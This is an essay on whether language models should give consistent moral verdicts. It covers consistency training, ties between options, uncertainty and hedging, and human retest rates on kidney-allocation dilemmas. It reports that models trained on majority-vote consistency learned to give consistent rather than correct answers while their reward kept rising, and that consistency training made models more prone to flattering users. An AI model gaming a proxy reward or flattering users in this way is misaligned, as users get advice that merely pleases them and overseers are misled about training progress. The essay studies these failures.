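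Training for consistency alone has an obvious shortcut. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who argue that developers should train models this way, define a score $\phi$ that is 0 when a set of answers is consistent and −1 when it isn't. A model that answers "wrong" to every dilemma gets the highest possible score. They therefore combine consistency with an ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}$:

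$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, E[\phi]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. For moral dilemmas, $\mathcal{L}$ is hard to choose. If it rewards correct answers, someone has to supply them. If it keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, as Pres and colleagues also suggest, it discourages the shortcut but may preserve that version's mistakes. They also cite research in which consistency training made models more likely to flatter users.

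Experiments on tasks with known answers show how consistency can fail as a signal of correctness. In a common training method, a model answers the same question many times and is rewarded for answers that match the majority. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that this at first worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, but the models could then learn to give consistent answers instead of correct ones. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on science questions improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

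*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a case where the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 training steps while the reward kept rising. Someone watching only the consistency score would have thought training was going well.

Moral verdicts may be especially vulnerable to this problem because there are so few possible verdicts. In another experiment covered by the review, only 37 percent of majority answers were correct at the start, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority and so most went unrewarded. With only two possible verdicts, whenever the majority was wrong, the method would reward every wrong answer and no correct ones. If the majority were still right 37 percent of the time, only 37 percent of the rewards would be correct.

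Mistakes in the rewards do less damage if they don't all push the model in the same direction. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), majority voting succeeds or fails depending on whether its errors have a shared component across a batch of questions. A general lean towards answering "no", or towards blaming whoever isn't telling the story, would be a shared error. Paraphrases wouldn't remove it if the model leaned the same way under all of them. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used moral arguments for training, order effects shrank but accuracy on fables also fell, a small example of consistency improving without better judgment.

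*Checking the Checkers* reports that correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they picked problems at random. For moral judgment, correct labels could come from dilemmas on which nearly everyone agrees. Developers could also keep some of these dilemmas out of training and stop training if the model's accuracy on them begins to fall, even if its consistency is still improving.

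## When a changed verdict is not a mistake

Training a model to be consistent makes sense only if a changed verdict is a fault. The argument that it is one has two premises:

1. The two wordings pose the same question.
2. The same question deserves the same verdict.

If both are true and the verdicts differ, at least one verdict is mistaken or the difference is arbitrary. A verdict can be mistaken only if the question has a right answer. Even without a right answer, the difference is arbitrary if nothing about the case explains it.

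Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) make an especially strong version of the argument in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They compare an inconsistent moral adviser to a model that adds 3 and 1 to get 4, but adds 1 and 3 to get 5. We can tell that the model has made a mistake without reading its working. They apply this comparison to dilemmas on which they say reasonable people could disagree.

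The comparison with arithmetic is only partly apt, because a sum has one right answer while a moral dilemma may have more than one defensible verdict. If a model gives two conflicting verdicts and both are defensible, the conflict shows only that something other than the content of the case decided the verdict.

Tennant and colleagues simulated conversations with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, about 200 dilemmas, each with one consideration for an action and one against. Swapping the order of the two considerations changed the models' judgments in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. On average, the models gave more weight to the consideration that came last, but this effect was significant only when the two came in separate messages. The researchers used temperature zero and one random seed per model, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation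 between runs, although random variation wouldn't favor the last consideration.

The first premise could fail even here. A person who raises an objection after hearing the model's advice may care a lot about it, and Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that a user might bring up points later to persuade. The premise clearly fails when someone adds a relevant fact. In their example, you should normally keep a promise to meet a friend for coffee, but not if you learn on the way that your child has had a medical emergency. The models mostly handled this well. New relevant facts moved their advice by up to 0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1, while remarks about the weather had no effect.

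### Ties

Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and nothing that matters morally favors either of them. A model that chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Tuesday has not made a mistake, because either choice is acceptable. But the claim that A *ought* to get the kidney is false on both days, so a model that asserts it one day and denies it the next is wrong on one of them.

MoralChoice makes a model pick one of two actions, so a model that switches between equally good actions has not made a mistake. But equally good options do not justify switching when the question is whether an act was wrong. If telling her friend and keeping quiet were equally good, Dana did nothing wrong by keeping quiet, and a model should answer "not wrong" every time.

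Even in a tie, it matters what makes the choice vary. One model might pick a patient at random, while another might always pick the patient listed first.

| | Picks at random | Picks the first patient |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers to the same text differ | 50% | 0% |
| Two answers differ when the order is swapped | 50% | 100% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two orders | 0 bits | 1 bit |

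When two patients have equal claims to a kidney, one model might choose at random, giving each an equal chance, while another always chooses the patient listed first. The second model looks better in a test that only repeats the question, because its answer stays the same, but that answer depends on the order of the list. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, point out that the patients care who is chosen even though the person choosing may be indifferent. In a tie, random variation is therefore easier to defend than sensitivity to wording.

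To check whether a model is treating two options as tied, a researcher can make one slightly better. If the model splits its choices evenly between patients A and B because they are exactly tied, giving A one more expected year of life should make it choose A. If it still splits its choices evenly, the original split wasn't due to a tie. The model may be ignoring the difference, or the options may be so hard to compare that a small improvement doesn't settle which is better.

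### Uncertainty between moral views

Few dilemmas are exact ties. More often, one moral view condemns an act, another permits it, and it is reasonable to be unsure which is right. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that there is often no single correct answer when reasonable people disagree. Of the 69 papers they surveyed that evaluate the moral competence of language models, 52 compared verdicts with a reference standard and 28 tested consistency, but only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within the range of acceptable views.

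Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to assess both reasonableness and consistency. A model that alternates between two defensible verdicts is inconsistent, even though each verdict is reasonable. A model can also be consistently unreasonable, for example by always defending cruelty.

Reasonable disagreement between people doesn't justify one adviser alternating between their views. Two people who disagree about Dana can each have reasons they would give again tomorrow, but an adviser who condemns her in the morning and excuses her in the afternoon without learning anything new doesn't have that defense.

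Varying the verdict is also a poor way to act on uncertainty. Suppose there is a right answer, and a model is justifiably 70 percent confident that Dana was wrong. In cases like this, it will be right 70 percent of the time if it always answers "wrong", but 58 percent of the time if it answers "wrong" in 70 percent of its replies.

The variation does convey the model's uncertainty, but only to someone who asks many times.

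A better argument for variation applies when millions of people consult the same model. If everyone received the same verdict on a contested question, the model could reduce disagreement worth having. With varied answers, each side would reach some people, but each person would see only one verdict, without knowing that others had received the opposite one. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influenced users' judgment, so people may well adopt whichever verdict they get.

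### One hedged answer

A model could instead give everyone the same hedged answer, such as that Dana was probably wrong because her friend would want to know, but that someone who thinks outsiders should stay out of a marriage could reasonably disagree. This seems better than varying the verdict, at least for advice. Each person learns the model's verdict and how close the case is, and gets the same answer if they ask again.

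A model can acknowledge doubt without becoming less consistent. The training that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave their Gemma model reduced order effects, and the model recognized ambiguity slightly more often (19.1 percent, up from 16.0 percent).

A model that calls every case difficult would be perfectly consistent but useless, as would one that gives the same verdict on every case. A model should not hedge when the case is clear.

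Tests can also create inconsistency by forbidding hedges. A model that would call Dana's case close every time may give varying verdicts if the researcher accepts only "wrong" or "not wrong". Adding "too close to call" as an option would show how much of the variation comes from the forced choice. A researcher could also ask for a confidence level and compare it with the model's verdicts. If the model reports 70 percent confidence under every wording that Dana was wrong, but calls her wrong only 30 percent of the time under wording C, its stated confidence doesn't describe its behavior under that wording.

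Hedging is not enough when a model has to act. A system that allocates kidneys, for example, must choose someone. It could settle close calls by lottery or by a rule people agreed on beforehand, and tell the patients that it did so.

### Justified and transparent inconsistency

In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026) distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each, inconsistency is sometimes justified and even desirable. They keep consistency as a norm that other considerations can override. In their view, a model may depart from it if recognizable moral or contextual reasons justify the departure and the model makes those reasons transparent.

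They also criticize recent benchmarks for treating consistency as always good, and outline an alternative format that allows for legitimate inconsistency. The criticism is fair when a test would give full marks to a model that answers every question the same way, but it is weaker against tests that also include cases where the verdict should change.

Their standard justifies fewer changed verdicts than the paper's title might suggest. When a researcher sends identical text twice, there is no moral or contextual reason for the verdicts to differ. A difference would be justified only if the model deliberately chose at random, as in a lottery, and disclosed that it had. Strict paraphrases are much the same, because they contain the same facts and no new hints about blame. Looser rewordings could supply a contextual reason. A frightened friend and a philosophy student may need different replies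 to the same question, although that seems a better reason to change the tone and practical advice than the verdict.

Transparency is also hard across separate conversations. Someone who asks once sees a single verdict and can't tell that another wording would have produced a different one. To be transparent, the model's answer would have to include a warning that the case is close, which would make it a hedged answer again.

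The strongest objection to defending changed verdicts is that people who ask in different words get different advice for no reason they could accept. Suppose two of Dana's friends ask a model about her silence, using different words to state the same facts. The model tells one that she did wrong and the other that she did not. No fact about Dana explains the difference. The wording caused it, but that gives neither friend a reason to accept it. This objection holds even if the question has no right answer. It is weaker if the model told both friends that the case was close, and stronger if it gave both a confident verdict and they acted on it.

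The same complaint applies when both sides of a quarrel ask for advice. Using ELEPHANT, a test of flattery, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured how often the Gemma model sided with the narrator when each side told the story. The rate was 45.3 percent before training and 44.0 percent afterwards. In these cases, each party could believe that an impartial adviser had backed them.

The philosophy paper *Inconsistency in Ethics* (2020) accepts that consistent moral beliefs help people to be clear and responsible, but argues that inconsistency can also be productive. This is plausible for a person who notices that two of their judgments conflict and rethinks them. But when a model gives conflicting answers to two people in separate conversations, neither conversation contains both answers, so nothing productive follows unless someone compares them.

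### How often people change their verdicts

People also make inconsistent moral judgments. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of the moral judgment model Delphi, lists emotion, self-interest and distorted thinking among the causes. It asks whether these apply to a computer model and, if they don't, whether a model could have legitimate causes of its own. The human causes explain inconsistency more than they justify it, but how often people change their verdicts still gives us some idea of how much consistency to expect from an adviser.

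Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over the course of the study. Each person took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in factors such as expected years of life gained and time spent waiting. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with more people and fewer sessions. The table shows how often people departed from their own most common choice.

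| Experiment | People | Sessions | Cases | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, second experiment | 52 | Up to 10 in two weeks | Clear | 0.4–1.0% |
| Same experiment | 52 | Up to 10 in two weeks | Controversial | 12.1–14.2% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | 3 to 5 in up to two weeks | Easy to hard | 6–20% |

Two answers from the same person differ more often than these percentages suggest. Based on the averages and standard deviations that Boerstler and colleagues report, the chance is about 17 to 20 percent on the controversial cases. That is less than half the chance that answers from two different people would differ, which is 40 to 50 percent.

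Boerstler and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they fitted statistical models to people's choices and compared the models' predictions. Models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of all possible comparisons, and models fitted to different people on 73.4 percent. But each within-person model used only one session's data, while the between-person models used all of a person's sessions. Having less data made the within-person models noisier, which makes people look less consistent with themselves. Even simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached only 88.6 percent agreement.

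Earlier research on sacrificial dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, found a similar amount of change. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8 to 20 percent of participants switched sides between sessions about a week apart. Most of these switches don't seem to have been deliberate changes of mind. People who switched once were more likely to switch again in a third session, and only about a fifth of the switches came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them.

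Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In the kidney experiment, people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one controversial case. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal priority. Boerstler and colleagues estimated these priorities partly from the repeated answers, which could produce some of that relation automatically. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating priorities only from comparisons that weren't repeated, and still found that people changed their answers more often on closer calls.

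All these experiments repeated a case with roughly the same content. To study how people respond to rewording, most researchers gave different wordings to different groups. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that this design alone can't show how large framing effects are, so they had the same people judge both versions. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in group averages, just as they can in a model's overall rates.

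### Retesting people and resampling models

A model's noise floor and a person's retest rate measure different things. People may remember an earlier answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent. To prevent this, both kidney experiments swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features. The human rates therefore include any effect of presentation, so the fairest comparison is with a model that receives the options in a random order each time rather than identical text.

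People also learn from being asked. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, participants whose answers were fairly stable came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues think that an AI system meant to reflect people's values should follow changes that come from working out what matters and ignore those that come from tiredness, but they found that it is rarely possible to tell from choices alone which has happened. When a researcher resamples a model in fresh conversations, the model starts from the same state each time, so a different verdict can't come from reconsidering the previous one.

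The human figures probably come from unusually diligent people. Only 404 of the 1,410 participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. Both studies asked members of the public about hypothetical patients. Doctors making real decisions might be more or less stable.

A model as consistent as a typical person might still not be consistent enough. We tolerate some wavering in people partly because they can't easily avoid it, whereas a developer can ask a model the same question many times and report the majority verdict. Under wording C, two single answers differ 42 percent of the time, but two majority verdicts, each based on 21 answers, would differ only about 5 percent of the time. Like greedy decoding, reporting the majority would not remove the effect of wording and would hide how divided the answers were, so the developer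 should also report the split.
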